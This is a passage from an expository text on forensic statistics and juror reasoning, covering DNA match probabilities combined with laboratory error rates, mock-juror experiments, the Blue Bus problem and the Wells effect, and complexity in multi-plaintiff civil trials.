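If the laboratory always reports a match when the defendant is the source, the likelihood ratio is 1 divided by the probability that it reports a match when he is not. That probability is the random match probability (RMP) plus the false positive rate times the probability that there is no coincidental match. With an RMP of 1 in 1 billion and a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, the sum is 0.000000001 + 0.001 × 0.999999999, or about 0.001, and the likelihood ratio is about 1,000. If the laboratory tested a billion innocent people, about one would match by coincidence and about a million would be reported as matches by mistake.

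| RMP | LR with no laboratory error | LR with 1 false positive in 1,000 | LR with 1 false positive in 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 91 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 million | 999 | 100 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 billion | 1,000 | 100 |

The likelihood ratio can never exceed 1 divided by the false positive rate. In the town of 10,000 people, a 1-in-1-billion match with no other evidence against the suspect would give odds of about 100,000 to 1 that he is the source if laboratories never erred. With a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, the odds are only about 1 to 10, a probability of about 9%. An RMP of 1 in 1,000 with no laboratory error would give the same result.

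Koehler's 1996 article justifies the calculation on the grounds that the jury's evidence is a report of a match, not the match itself. The report is like an eyewitness's statement that the defendant looks like the robber, and nobody treats eyewitnesses as infallible.

If the question is whether the suspect was at the scene, the chance of a frame-up lowers the likelihood ratio further, as in Tribe's palm-print example. Koehler applies this to O. J. Simpson, whose lawyers alleged that the police had planted his blood. A juror who thought there was a 20% chance of planting should have used a likelihood ratio of at most 5 for the claim that Simpson had contact with the scene. Koehler thinks DNA experts should not address such questions, since their training does not help them estimate the chance of a frame-up.

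### Whether an error rate belongs in the calculation

Researchers estimate false positive rates from proficiency tests, in which laboratories compare samples whose origins the organizers know. Koehler, Chia and Lindsey (1995) analyzed five sets of results from dozens of DNA laboratories between 1988 and 1994. The rates ranged from one in several hundred to one in several thousand, which implies likelihood ratios of several hundred to several thousand. Other estimates from the same period, listed by Koehler, range from 0.08% to 4%, which would cap the likelihood ratio at 1,250 and 25 respectively. These data come from the early years of DNA typing and may not describe a laboratory today. But the spread shows that the error rate matters more than whether the profile occurs in one person in a million or one in a billion.

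Laboratory error rates and match probabilities can be combined because both are chances of the same event, a reported match to someone who did not leave the trace. *Errors in forensic DNA testing are still pervasive* (2018), a post by a former expert witness on the blog Why Evolution Is True, describes prosecutors mistakenly arguing that the two were "apples and oranges" and couldn't be combined.

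The National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, argued more convincingly in 1996 that experts should not combine error rates with match probabilities because no reliable method exists for finding the probability of error in a particular case. Koehler replied that this argument neglects base rates. Every laboratory can point to an experienced analyst or a double-checked result, but not every laboratory can be better than average. He also calculated that a laboratory that makes no mistakes in 10 tests could still have an error rate as high as 26% (with 95% confidence), and one that makes none in 100 tests could have a rate of up to 3%. By the same formula, it would take about 3,000 tests without an error to show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000.

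The Council was right that an industry-wide error rate is not the chance that this laboratory erred with this sample. If several laboratories test separate samples and agree, a mistake becomes much less likely, as Koehler accepts, although a label switched at the start would mislead all of them. But an expert who leaves out the error rate is in effect assuming it is zero, which has even less support than the industry-wide rate.

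### How mock jurors combine the two numbers

Koehler, Chia and Lindsey gave mock jurors a random match probability (RMP) of 1 in 1 billion together with a laboratory error rate of 2% or 0.1%. Kaye and colleagues report that jurors who received only the RMP convicted twice as often as those who received the laboratory's error rate or a single figure combining the two.

Kaye and colleagues list these judgments as erroneous, but the drop in convictions may have been an improvement. Suppose a juror convicts if she thinks guilt is at least 90% likely, and nobody disputes that the source of the DNA is guilty. With a 2% error rate, the likelihood ratio is about 50, so she should convict only if she thought the probability of guilt was at least 15% before considering the DNA evidence. With an error rate of 0.1%, she needs a starting probability of only about 1%. If she accepts the 1 in 1 billion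 figure and ignores the possibility of error, almost any prior suspicion is enough. Learning the error rate should therefore change many verdicts when the other evidence is weak, but few when it is strong.

Schklar and Diamond (1999), in *Juror Reactions to DNA Evidence*, tested how people combine the risk of a coincidental match with the risk of a laboratory error. They had 219 psychology students read a two-page account of a sexual assault trial in which the defendant's DNA matched semen stains. Each student read one of seven versions of the expert's testimony, with a random match probability (RMP), a laboratory error rate or both. According to Kaye and colleagues, some students read about an RMP of 2 in 100 and a false positive rate of 1 in 1 billion, while others read the same numbers reversed. The two risks add up to about 2% either way, so the match has a likelihood ratio of about 50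 in both versions.

The students combined the numbers incorrectly, and they gave the match less weight than Bayes' theorem prescribes. There are many ways to get the combination wrong, and some are much worse than others. This is what several strategies would produce for an RMP of 1 in 1 billion and a false positive rate of 2%:

| What the juror does with the two numbers | Chance of a match report if he is not the source | Likelihood ratio |
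| --- | --- | --- |
| Adds them (correct) | 2% | 50 |
| Averages the two probabilities | 1% | 100 |
| Picks a number midway in powers of ten | 1 in 224,000 | 224,000 |
| Ignores the error rate | 1 in 1 billion | 1 billion |
| Multiplies them | 1 in 50 billion | 50 billion |

Averaging the two probabilities is wrong but does little harm, because the answer is never off by more than a factor of two. Multiplying them is the worst mistake, because it gives the chance that a coincidence and a laboratory error both happen, when either alone is enough to incriminate an innocent person.

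Jurors who hear two numbers may also rely on only the more impressive one. In an experiment on suspects whom the police had found by searching a DNA database, some community members heard both a random match probability of 1 in 3 billion and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a match in the database. They responded much like those who had heard only 1 in 3 billion.

People who ignore error rates should give DNA matches too much weight, but Schklar and Diamond's students gave them too little. Thompson et al. think the answer scale hid some overweighting, because a juror whose correct answer is 98% can overestimate by only two points. They ran two experiments, one with undergraduates and one with members of a county jury pool. Thompson and Newman say that the jury-pool participants used the scale where each step is ten times the last. Participants' estimates of guilt and their verdicts changed in the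 right direction when the risk of a false report changed. On average, they gave DNA about the right weight, except when that risk was high compared with the random match probability, when they gave it too much.

In Reiser's thesis, by contrast, the laboratory error rate made no difference to mock jurors. In her second experiment, some participants read an error rate along with the DNA match and others did not, and the other evidence was either strong or weak. Reiser based her experiments on the story model, and a laboratory mistake is hard to fit into a story about a crime unless a lawyer explains how it happened, for example by suggesting that a careless analyst mislabeled a tube.

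### When an error rate makes jurors more willing to convict

In *Juror Understanding of DNA Evidence*, Nance and Morris (2005) gave members of an Illinois jury pool a DNA match with a random match probability (RMP) of 1 in 40,000 and told some of them that the false positive rate was 1 in 1,000. Where the error rate had a noticeable effect, it unexpectedly raised the estimated probability of guilt and the willingness to convict.

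The error rate should have reduced the weight of the evidence, because it cuts the likelihood ratio from 40,000 to about 976, but it should have changed few verdicts. A juror who started at 10% should end at 99.98% without the error rate and 99.1% with it. The difference is large only for jurors who started very low. A juror who started at 1% should end at 99.8% without the error rate and 91% with it. The experiment therefore had little chance of finding a large drop, but this cannot explain an increase.

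The error rate may have reassured people who already distrusted the laboratory. Participants typically gave the match a likelihood ratio of only about 7, as if they expected 14% of innocent suspects to match. A juror who expects that should find an error rate of 1 in 1,000 reassuring and raise her likelihood ratio from 7 to nearly 1,000. An expert who volunteers an error rate may also seem more honest or more careful. Averaging 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 40,000 would not explain the result, because it gives about 1 in 1,950, which is weaker evidence than 1 in 40,000 alone.

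The reassurance explanation conflicts with what people say when asked directly. *How Trial Judges Should Think About Forensic Science Evidence*, in *Judicature*, cites a survey in which the median estimate of the chance that an examiner errs was 1 in 10 million for DNA and 1 in 100,000 for document examination. Anyone who meant 1 in 10 million literally should be alarmed by an error rate of 1 in 1,000. But most people have no experience with such small probabilities, and "1 in 10 million" may only mean "very unlikely". Someone who gives that estimate may still feel uneasy when a defendant's freedom depends on one test.

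### Whether distrustful jurors count error twice

A juror who distrusts laboratories may discount a match as soon as she hears about it. If the expert then gives an error rate, or a likelihood ratio that already includes one, she may discount the match again for the same risk.

Counting the laboratory's error rate twice hardly matters if the juror adds probabilities. Suppose the expert's likelihood ratio of 1,000 already includes a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, and the juror, not realizing this, adds another 1 in 1,000. Her ratio falls to 500. If she thinks the true rate is 1 in 50, she should use a ratio of 50, and mistakenly adding the expert's rate lowers it only to 48. Double counting is dangerous when she discounts by feel. She might hear "1 in 1 billion", privately treat it as modest evidence with a ratio of 50, then hear that the laboratory makes mistakes and cut the ratio again,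 to 5.

Schklar and Diamond found that students' beliefs about laboratory errors and deliberate tampering affected how much weight they gave the match. This shows that people bring their own estimates of error rates to the trial, but not that they count them twice. Those beliefs are not always well informed. In the mock trial on mitochondrial DNA that Hans describes, people who feared contamination also understood the evidence less well.

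Nance and Morris's result is evidence against double counting, since jurors who discounted a match a second time on hearing the error rate should have become less willing to convict. Thompson and Newman's experiment cannot settle whether jurors double count, because participants estimated the chance of a laboratory error only after hearing the expert and reaching their verdicts. Their estimates may therefore reflect the testimony, their earlier beliefs or an attempt to justify the verdict. Researchers could separate these explanations by asking for estimates both before and after the testimony.

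### When the defense points out the risk of error

Fingerprint and firearms examiners have usually testified that the defendant's finger or gun made the mark, without giving a match probability. The false positive rate is then the only number a jury can use to judge how strong the evidence is.

*How Jurors Evaluate Fingerprint Evidence* describes two experiments on fingerprint testimony. The examiner's wording for a match had little effect on judgments of guilt. But participants gave the fingerprint less weight when the examiner admitted that he could have made a mistake, whether the prosecution or the defense was questioning him. The admission had less effect when he also explained how he compared prints. A prosecutor can therefore reduce its effect by having the examiner explain his method, even if the explanation doesn't make an error any less likely.

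CSAFE, an American research center for forensic statistics, summarizes a 2020 experiment by Garrett, Crozier and Grady with about 900 participants. Learning an error rate made participants less likely to vote guilty when a fingerprint examiner had declared an identification. It did not have this effect when the expert had compared voices, a newer technique that participants trusted less from the start. This is also evidence against double counting, because the participants who doubted the evidence most at the start did not discount it further when they learned the error rate. A defense lawyer may therefore gain most by presenting error rates for techniques that jurors already trust.

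Reiser describes an experiment by Lieberman and colleagues in which a defense lawyer cross-examined a DNA expert either about weaknesses in the evidence, such as contamination, or about the expert's own credentials and pay. When the lawyer asked about the evidence, jurors convicted less often if the laboratory had a reputation for being unreliable and more often if it had a good reputation. They evidently applied a general risk at the laboratory to the case before them. Koehler wanted jurors to do the same with proficiency tests, although a reputation is much easier to grasp than an error rate.

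In *Demonstrative Evidence and the Use of Algorithms in Jury Trials*, Rogers and Vanderplas (2023) had 569 people read testimony about an attempted robbery in which only a bullet comparison linked the defendant to the crime. Some versions added a computer algorithm's match score, and some added pictures. Participants rated the examiner's reliability and credibility near the top of the scale in every version, which left little room to detect differences between them. They concluded that future transcripts need to give participants more reason to question the examiner, as a competent defense lawyer would.

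## Why jurors resist verdicts based on statistics alone

Naked statistical evidence is a base rate or proportion that a party offers as proof without any evidence specific to the person or event in the case. If one company owns 80% of the buses on a road, for example, a lawyer might offer that share as proof that one of its buses caused an accident there. A random match probability, by contrast, helps jurors weigh a specific trace, such as blood on a floor or a hair in a sweatshirt. Mock jurors tend to give match statistics too little weight, but most refuse to find anyone liable on a naked statistic, even when they accept the number.

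A DNA match and the company's share of the buses have different likelihood ratios. If a suspect did not leave the blood, his DNA would probably not match it, so a match raises the odds that he did. But the company would own 80% of the buses whichever bus caused the accident, so its share has a likelihood ratio of about 1. The share sets the prior odds at 4 to 1 that one of the company's buses was responsible, and no other evidence changes those odds.

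### A bus in Winthrop and a crowd at a rodeo

At about 1 a.m. on February 6, 1941, Betty Smith was driving along Main Street in Winthrop, Massachusetts, when an oncoming bus forced her to swerve into a parked car. She could describe the bus only as a "great big, long, wide affair". She sued Rapid Transit, which had the only franchise for a bus line on that street. According to its timetable, a bus was due to leave the end of the line at 12:45 for a half-hour trip along Main Street.

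The trial judge directed a verdict for the company without letting the jury decide, and the state's highest court upheld him. Spalding (1945) wrote for that court in *Smith v. Rapid Transit, Inc* that a private or chartered bus could have been using the street. He conceded that the mathematical chances perhaps somewhat favored Smith, but wrote that finding the company liable required "actual belief" in her claim. He quoted an earlier decision that held that a court could not find that a particular man did not die of cancer merely because most men don't.

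Nobody calculated the chances in *Smith*, but scholars later invented cases with exact numbers. In the best known, a bus hits someone who cannot tell its color, on a road where the Blue Bus Company runs most of the buses. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, only 499 of whom paid. The organizer sues a randomly chosen spectator for gatecrashing, with no tickets or witnesses to show who paid, and there is a 50.1% chance that this spectator did not. In a criminal version by the legal scholar Charles Nesson, all but one of a group of prisoners took part in killing a guard. If there are 25 prisoners, any one of them is 96% likely to be guilty.

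### The Wells effect

In 1992 the psychologist Gary Wells ran a series of experiments based on the bus case. A color-blind woman, Mrs. Prob, sues the Blue Bus Company because a bus killed her dog on a road that only the Blue and Gray companies use. *The Effects of Low versus High Cognitive Load on Judgments of Probability*, an honors thesis (Tripp, 2010), describes two of the versions. In one, the Blue Bus Company accounted for 80% of the traffic. In the other, an attendant at a weigh station ten minutes down the road had logged a blue bus ten minutes before the accident, and his entries were right 80% of the time. Participants were far more likely to find the company liable when the evidence was the attendant's entry.

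Wells also compared two versions of the case that both relied on tire tracks, as described in *The Role of Mental Simulation in Causal Decision Making* (Niedermeier, 1999). In the first, an investigator found that the tracks matched eight of the Blue company's ten buses and two of the Gray company's ten. In the second, he used a matching technique that was right 80% of the time and testified that, based on the result, he believed a blue bus had killed the dog. Both groups put the probability that a blue bus did it at about 80%, but fewer than 20% of the first group found the Blue company liable, compared with nearly 70% of the second. Wells found similar reluctance among experienced trial judges.

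The Wells effect is the tendency of mock jurors to resist finding a defendant liable on naked statistics, even when they rate the probability as highly as they do with other evidence. Wells had told participants to decide by the preponderance of the evidence, the usual civil standard, which asks whether a claim is more likely true than not. If people decided by comparing their probability with a threshold, they should have reached the same verdicts when their probabilities were equal, so Wells rejected models that assume this.

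The matching ratings are weaker evidence than they seem, though. As Tripp notes, participants could easily take their estimate straight from the testimony, and two people who both wrote "80%" may not have been equally convinced.

Wells proposed that jurors act on evidence only if their view of what happened affects whether they believe the evidence, which he called fact-to-evidence reasoning. For example, if a gray bus killed a dog, an investigator who believed the bus was blue was wrong. But testimony that the tire tracks match 80% of the blue buses would still be true, so a juror can accept it and also believe that a gray bus killed the dog.

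### Imagining the other bus

In *Jurors' Use of Naked Statistical Evidence*, Niedermeier, Kerr and Messé (1999) tested several explanations in three experiments. They found the most consistent support for their own proposal, that jurors are reluctant to find a defendant liable when they can easily imagine how somebody else was responsible. In Wells's first tire-track version, two actual gray buses fit the tracks, and either could have hit the dog. To test their idea, the researchers wrote a version in which the tracks partly matched only one blue bus and one gray bus, with an 80% chance that the blue one was responsible.

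| Study | Evidence | Average or typical estimate that a blue bus did it | Found the company liable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wells | Tracks match 80% of blue buses and 20% of gray ones | about 80% | under 20% |
| Wells | Investigator believes it was a blue bus, from a test that is right 80% of the time | about 80% | nearly 70% |
| Niedermeier and colleagues | Tracks fully match 8 of 10 blue buses and 2 of 10 gray ones | about 80% | 25% |
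| Niedermeier and colleagues | Tracks partly match one bus of each color, with an 80% chance that it was the blue one | about 80% | 47% |
| Tripp | Tracks match 80% of blue buses and 20% of gray ones | 77% | 9 of 25 (36%) |
| Tripp | Attendant who is right 80% of the time logged a blue bus | 69% | 13 of 22 (59%) |

Fact-to-evidence reasoning cannot explain the rise from 25% to 47%, because "an 80% chance that it was the blue one" can be true even if the gray one killed the dog. Participants said it was easier to imagine a gray bus killing the dog when two gray buses fully matched.

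An experiment by Dale Miller and colleagues, which Niedermeier describes, shows the same habit outside court. A boy who likes only chocolate chip cookies promises to take a cookie from the jar with his eyes closed, and comes back with a chocolate chip one. People suspected him of peeking more when the jar held 1 chocolate chip cookie and 19 oatmeal ones than when it held 10 and 190. The chance of an honest lucky draw is 5% either way, but people can picture more ways for it to happen when there are ten chocolate chip cookies.

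A defense lawyer can suggest an alternative explanation. In another experiment by Niedermeier and colleagues, the lawyer asked whether a second bus might have driven over the guilty bus's tracks and left its own. The investigator agreed that this was possible but said he had seen no sign of it. Participants became much less willing to find the company liable, although the exchange added no real evidence.

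Ease of imagining is probably not the whole explanation. According to Tripp, participants' ratings of it only partly explained their verdicts. In the first experiment of his dissertation, Niedermeier warned some of 72 students that a later vehicle can spoil a tire-track match. Of those warned, 24% found the company liable, compared with 39% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The warning also lowered participants' average probability estimate from 70% to 62%, so any change in verdicts came with a change in belief. Both averages were still well above 50%, yet most participants in each group did not find the company liable.

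*Disjunction Between Probability and Verdict in Juror Decision Making* (Arkes, Shoots-Reinhard and Mayes, 2012) reports five further experiments that replicated the Wells effect and found other factors that changed verdicts but not probability estimates. Adding a second witness whose testimony was worthless as evidence significantly influenced verdicts without changing the estimated probability that the Blue Bus Company was responsible. Of these results, this one makes the jurors' behavior hardest to defend. In another of the experiments, better evidence raised both the estimated probability and the number of liability verdicts. Mock jurors therefore use probability along with other factors when they reach a verdict.

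Some of the reluctance may come from confusion about the legal standard. Tripp gave her 152 students a short definition of "preponderance of the evidence" and immediately asked them to pick its meaning from a list. She excluded the 38 who chose the wrong answer or said they did not know. The effect persisted among the rest, though the groups were small. She reports liability rates of 44% for the attendant and 24% for the tire tracks, but these figures include versions in which the evidence favored a gray bus, which the table above leaves out. McKinlay (2017), in *Adding a numerical description to civil standard of proof jury instructions*, tried stating the standard as a 51% probability as well as in words, with evidence that made liability 70%, 51% or 50.01% likely. His 67 law students still had trouble assigning liability correctly from probabilistic evidence.

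The reluctance extends beyond statistical evidence. *Seeing is Believing*, by Zamir, Ritov and Teichman (2014), reports four experiments on circumstantial evidence, which requires jurors to infer what happened. Earlier studies had found that people hesitate to impose liability on such evidence even when it is more reliable than direct evidence. The hesitation remained when the researchers controlled for whether the evidence was statistical, for people's probability estimates, and for how well the evidence excluded rival accounts. They call this an anti-inference bias. Judges commonly instruct fact-finders to weigh both kinds of evidence without prejudice against the circumstantial kind, as Zamir, Harlev and Ritov note in *New Evidence About Circumstantial Evidence*, and the bias conflicts with that instruction.

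### The argument that jurors are being irrational

The argument against the jurors is short:

1. In a civil case, a jury should find the defendant liable if the claim against it is more than 50% likely to be true.
2. On the evidence in the case, it is 80% likely that a blue bus killed the dog.
3. Therefore the jury should find the Blue Bus Company liable.

Counting mistakes strengthens the argument for verdicts based on statistics alone. In 100 cases like Blue Bus, a jury that always finds the company liable will be wrong about 20 times, and one that never does, about 80 times. The gain is tiny in the gatecrasher case, where suing all 1,000 spectators produces 499 wrong verdicts if the organizer always wins and 501 if he always loses. Shaviro, in *Statistical Probability Evidence and the Appearance of Justice*, points out that a conviction based on an eyewitness may also be mistaken, and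 that a statistic only makes the risk more obvious. The law review article *Statistical Evidence* (2022) applies the same reasoning to criminal trials and argues that statistics alone should be enough to convict.

A juror in a real trial could reasonably dispute the second premise. Mrs. Prob could have asked both companies for their timetables, and a juror might suspect that she did and found that they weakened her case. In *Smith*, too, a franchise doesn't show how many chartered buses use a street at night. These are good reasons to put the probability below 80%, and perhaps below 50%. But they cannot fully excuse mock jurors who themselves estimated it at 70% or 80%, unless those participants were only repeating the number in the case.

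Most defenders of the reluctance therefore attack the first premise. Spalding did so when he asked for actual belief. Someone can be 99.9% sure that a lottery ticket will lose without believing outright that it will, which is why she keeps it. The legal scholar Wright similarly argues that, under standards of proof that demand near-certainty, no statistical probability is high enough unless the judge or jury is convinced of the facts. This is a serious challenge to legal probabilism, the use of probability to analyze evidence and standards of proof, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* notes that philosophers have given it much attention in recent years. Ross says that the Wells effect vindicates philosophers' judgments about such cases. The effect does show that other people share those judgments, but that doesn't make them correct, since people also share the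 prosecutor's fallacy. To justify the reluctance, its defenders have to explain what naked statistics lack and why that should matter to a court.

### Sensitivity and causal connection

David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher think statistical evidence lacks sensitivity to the truth. A belief is sensitive if the person would not have held it had it been false. (Researchers use the word differently when they measure whether jurors give stronger evidence more weight.) If a gray bus had killed the dog, the weigh attendant would probably have written "gray", and a juror who relied on him would not have blamed the Blue company. A juror who relied on the traffic share would still have blamed it.

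Roush, in *Knowledge, Evidence, and Naked Statistics*, asks whether a verdict should depend only on the posterior probability or also on the likelihoods. The traffic share and the attendant's entry both give a posterior probability of 80%. But the entry has a likelihood ratio of 4, because the attendant writes "blue" for 80% of blue buses and 20% of gray ones, while the traffic share has a ratio of 1.

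If jurors cared about sensitivity, they would accept the attendant's evidence and reject the traffic share, as they did. But they would also accept Wells's tire tracks, which most of them rejected. The tracks fit 80% of blue buses and 20% of gray ones, so their likelihood ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4, the same as for the attendant's entry. With ten buses in each company and no other reason to suspect either, the tracks are as strong as the entry and just as sensitive. Perhaps participants heard "80% of the Blue company's buses" as another market share and missed the connection with the accident, in which case they were trying to apply a sound principle but misapplied it.

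Judith Jarvis Thomson, another philosopher, argued in 1986 that evidence must have the right causal connection to the fact it is used to prove. A blue bus causes a witness to see blue, but the accident did not cause the Blue company's share of the traffic. Her view fits the traffic share and the attendant, but it also has trouble with the tire tracks, because the bus that hit the dog made them. A defender of Thomson could reply that the tracks prove only the type of tire, and that a juror still needs the proportions to get from the tire to the company. But a juror also needs random match probabilities to get from a DNA match to a suspect. Thomson's view also would not justify the general reluctance to rely on circumstantial evidence that Zamir and colleagues found, because such evidence often has an excellent causal connection to the crime, as a burglar's fingerprint does.

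### Normic support

The philosopher Martin Smith holds that evidence gives normic support to a claim if the claim could not be false, given that evidence, without some explanation. If the attendant wrote "blue" but the bus was gray, there must be an explanation, such as poor light or a slip of the pen. No explanation is needed if 80% of the buses are blue and a gray one hit the dog, since some accidents will involve gray buses.

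Normic support fits the tire-track results better than sensitivity or causal connection does. Two gray buses matched the tracks completely, so one of them could have killed the dog without anyone having made a mistake. When the investigator said he believed it was a blue bus, the company could be innocent only if he was wrong, and participants found against it far more often. Normic support is also close to what Niedermeier and colleagues measured, because a possibility that needs no explanation is usually easy to imagine.

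Jurors' verdicts depart from normic support when a defense lawyer suggests an explanation. A second bus driving over the first set of tracks and leaving its own would still be unusual, so suggesting it should not reduce the normic support for the claim, yet it reduced liability verdicts. The effect of the worthless witness in Arkes and colleagues' experiment is also hard to explain by normic support, or by the other accounts. Anyone defending the jurors has to treat these results as ordinary errors that exist alongside a reasonable concern.

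Martin Smith's view also implies that a DNA match alone is not enough to convict, because a coincidental match needs no explanation. In one California case, the police compared DNA from a 1972 murder with 338,000 profiles and found a single match, John Puckett. An expert put the chance that a random person would match at 1 in 1.1 million. At that rate, a search of 338,000 unrelated people would produce about 0.3 coincidental matches on average. The jury convicted Puckett, but the jurors also knew that he had lived in the area and had been convicted of sexual assault, so the verdict does not show that they would have convicted him on the DNA evidence alone.

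### Incentives

Enoch, Spectre and Fisher think that a more accurate verdict matters more to the parties than whether a juror has knowledge in the philosopher's sense, so courts should not value sensitivity for its own sake. They defend the reluctance to rely on statistics alone by its effect on behavior. If the rodeo organizer could win against any spectator by citing the 50.1%, people who paid would face the same risk of losing in court as people who climbed the fence, so the threat of a lawsuit would give nobody a reason to pay. In the bus case, the Blue company would pay for every accident in which nobody could identify the bus, including the 20% that gray buses caused. The Gray company would pay for none of them and would have less reason to hire careful drivers. Injured people would also have less reason to look for better evidence.

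Incentives poorly explain how mock jurors decide, though they give courts a good reason to adopt a rule against naked statistics. Few people who read about a dead dog are likely to work out how their verdict would affect the Gray company's hiring. Jurors who reasoned this way should also be willing to rely on the tire tracks, because a gray bus would usually leave different tracks and its owner would then have to pay. A more direct test would keep the Blue company's share at 80% and vary whether a finding of liability could influence how anyone drives, for example by making both companies defunct in one version. Jurors who care about incentives should be more willing to find liability in that version, while the sensitivity, causal and normic accounts all predict no change.

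## Complexity and information load in civil trials

Jurors in the Blue Bus case answer one question about one accident and have almost nothing to remember. In a real lawsuit over asbestos or polluted water, jurors may listen to experts for weeks and then set a separate award for each of several plaintiffs. Around 1980, the federal appeals courts disagreed about whether such cases could be taken from juries despite the Seventh Amendment, which guarantees a jury in many federal civil cases. According to Lempert's *Civil Juries and Complex Cases* (1993), the Supreme Court had never settled the question, and most federal courts still felt bound to provide a jury whenever a party insisted.

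### What makes a trial complex

People call a trial complex for at least three reasons:

- Quantity of information: how many witnesses and documents jurors have to take in, and over how many days.
- Difficulty of content: how hard it is for a layperson to follow a given piece of evidence.
- Number of parties and decisions: how many plaintiffs and defendants there are, and how many separate answers the jury has to give.

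The number of decisions a jury must make can grow quickly as parties are added. Suppose ten workers sue one manufacturer over an illness. The jury decides once whether the manufacturer was negligent, then decides for each worker whether the product caused the illness and how much money is due, for a total of up to 21 decisions. If the workers sue five manufacturers, the jury may have to answer 5 questions about negligence, 50 about causation and 10 about money.

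A trial can be complex in one way but not another. A two-month trial about who said what at a series of meetings may be easy to follow, while an afternoon of testimony about a statistical model may be baffling. Vidmar, in *The Performance of the American Civil Jury*, complains that policy debates often blur such differences and treat a trial's length as a measure of its complexity. *Juror comprehension and complexity*, a 2001 article on three jury systems, questions how researchers measure complexity and whether it reduces comprehension at all.

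### Adding plaintiffs

The psychologists Irwin Horowitz and Kenneth Bordens have run most of the mock trials with several plaintiffs. In *The consolidation of plaintiffs* (2000), they showed 135 adults eligible for jury duty a five-to-six-hour trial in which the plaintiffs claimed different repetitive stress injuries. They randomly assigned participants to versions with 1, 2, 4, 6 or 10 plaintiffs, about 27 people per version.

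In one experiment, mock jurors were more likely to find the defendant liable as the number of plaintiffs increased, though awards peaked at four plaintiffs. Jurors also processed the evidence less well when there were more plaintiffs. Each extra plaintiff added both information and decisions, so the experiment can't show which of the two caused these effects.

The rise in liability when there are more plaintiffs can be reasonable. Ten people with the same complaint are stronger evidence against a product than one, provided the jury knows how many people used it. If 1 person in 100 develops the injury without using the product, ten cases among 1,000 users is the number expected from a harmless product, but ten cases among 50 users is 20 times the expected number. The effect on awards is harder to defend, because the number of other plaintiffs does not change how much harm a person's injury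 does to them.

An award can also depend on how badly hurt the other plaintiffs are. The Jury Expert, a magazine for trial consultants, summarizes a 1988 experiment by Horowitz and Bordens in which a severely injured plaintiff received less when joined with less injured plaintiffs than when suing alone. The total award rose, so the others must have received more. In an invented example, separate juries might give $1 million to the most severely injured plaintiff and $100,000 to each of three others, for a total of $1.3 million. A single jury might give the first plaintiff $800,000 and the others $250,000 each, for a total of $1.55 million.

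Courts can also divide a trial by issue, so that jurors decide whether a chemical causes a disease before they hear how the company behaved or how ill the plaintiffs are. In 1990 Horowitz and Bordens tested this with a simulated trial of a toxic tort, a lawsuit over illness blamed on a harmful substance. Some juries heard the evidence on causation, liability and damages together, and others heard the issues separately. The researchers also varied the order of the issues and how many decisions the juries made, from one to four, and recorded the deliberations.

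Juries that heard everything together found for the plaintiffs significantly more often, but juries in the divided trials gave higher awards on average. One possible explanation is that a doubtful jury in a single trial can compromise by finding for the plaintiff and awarding less. In a divided trial, doubtful juries may find for the defendant on the first question, so that only convinced juries set damages. Diamond and Salerno's *Empirical analysis of juries in tort cases* reviews other research that also suggests jurors discount damages when they are unsure about fault, and find it hard to stop even when told to.

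The juries in the 1990 experiment also decided every issue using all the evidence they had. They did so most when deciding whether the substance could cause the disease in anyone, the issue with the most ambiguous testimony. This is a clearer error than the higher liability rates in the experiment with ten plaintiffs, since evidence that a company hid complaints doesn't show what its product does to the body.

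Larger juries and note taking may limit some of these effects. In *The effects of jury size, evidence complexity, and note taking*, Horowitz and Bordens (2002) put 567 people in juries of six or twelve and showed them a videotaped trial with one or four plaintiffs. Six-person juries that did not take notes awarded multiple plaintiffs the most compensation.

### Technical language and heavy loads

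Researchers can test whether jurors distinguish among plaintiffs by giving the plaintiffs claims of different merit and checking whether the awards differ accordingly. ForsterLee, Horowitz and Bourgeois did this in *Juror Competence in Civil Trials* (1993), with 48 adults and four plaintiffs. They varied how technical the evidence was and whether the judge explained the law before or after it. Participants who heard the law first clearly distinguished among the four plaintiffs, and those who heard it afterwards did less well. Each version had about 12 participants, so the study could detect only large effects.

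*The Effects of Complexity on Jurors' Verdicts and Construction of Evidence* (Horowitz, Bordens and colleagues, 2001) varied the quantity of information separately from the difficulty of the language. The 120 mock jurors heard a trial with either a high or low information load, in which the experts spoke in either technical or less technical language. The evidence either clearly favored the plaintiffs or was ambiguous.

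Heavy information loads and technical language both made the evidence harder to process. When the evidence was ambiguous, jurors worked harder. They recalled more facts and came up with more alternative accounts of what had happened, but these accounts were of poorer quality and relied on less probative evidence. The number of facts jurors recalled was therefore a misleading measure of how well they coped.

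Technical language also made the experts more credible when the evidence was clear, which helped the plaintiffs, the side the evidence favored. *Complex scientific testimony* (1996), by Joel Cooper and colleagues, reports a more worrying result from a mock trial about whether chemicals had caused a plaintiff's illness. An expert with better credentials persuaded mock jurors more, but only when the testimony was highly complex. When it was simpler, they relied mainly on what the expert said.

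Difficult testimony is not always more persuasive. Diamond and Casper, in *Blindfolding the Jury to Verdict Consequences*, simulated a price-fixing case in which the expert used either a statistical model or a simple comparison with a "yardstick". Jurors thought the statistical expert had more expertise but was less clear, and neither approach was more persuasive. Diamond and Salerno suggest that jargon helps an expert only if jurors can roughly follow the testimony, and that jurors tend to ignore or reject what they cannot follow at all.

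### Complexity in 160 real trials

In a national field experiment reported in 1994, Larry Heuer and Steven Penrod studied complexity in 75 civil and 85 criminal trials before 103 judges in 33 states. Random assignment determined whether jurors could take notes and whether they could put written questions to witnesses. After each trial, judges and jurors received questionnaires, which 94% of the judges and 81% of the jurors returned.

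In Heuer and Penrod's study, judges rated the complexity of the evidence, the law and the lawyers' arguments. They also reported the trial's length and the number of witnesses, documents, parties and charges or claims. Using factor analysis, which identifies measures that rise and fall together, Heuer and Penrod found three components: the complexity of the evidence, the complexity of the law and the quantity of information. Trial length was related to the quantity and complexity of the evidence but was a poor measure of complexity by itself.

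Each component affected how jurors assessed the trial, but none affected how satisfied judges or jurors were with the verdict or predicted whether the judge and jury agreed on it. In the 67 civil trials with usable answers, judge and jury agreed 63% of the time, and the disagreements were split about equally between the two sides.

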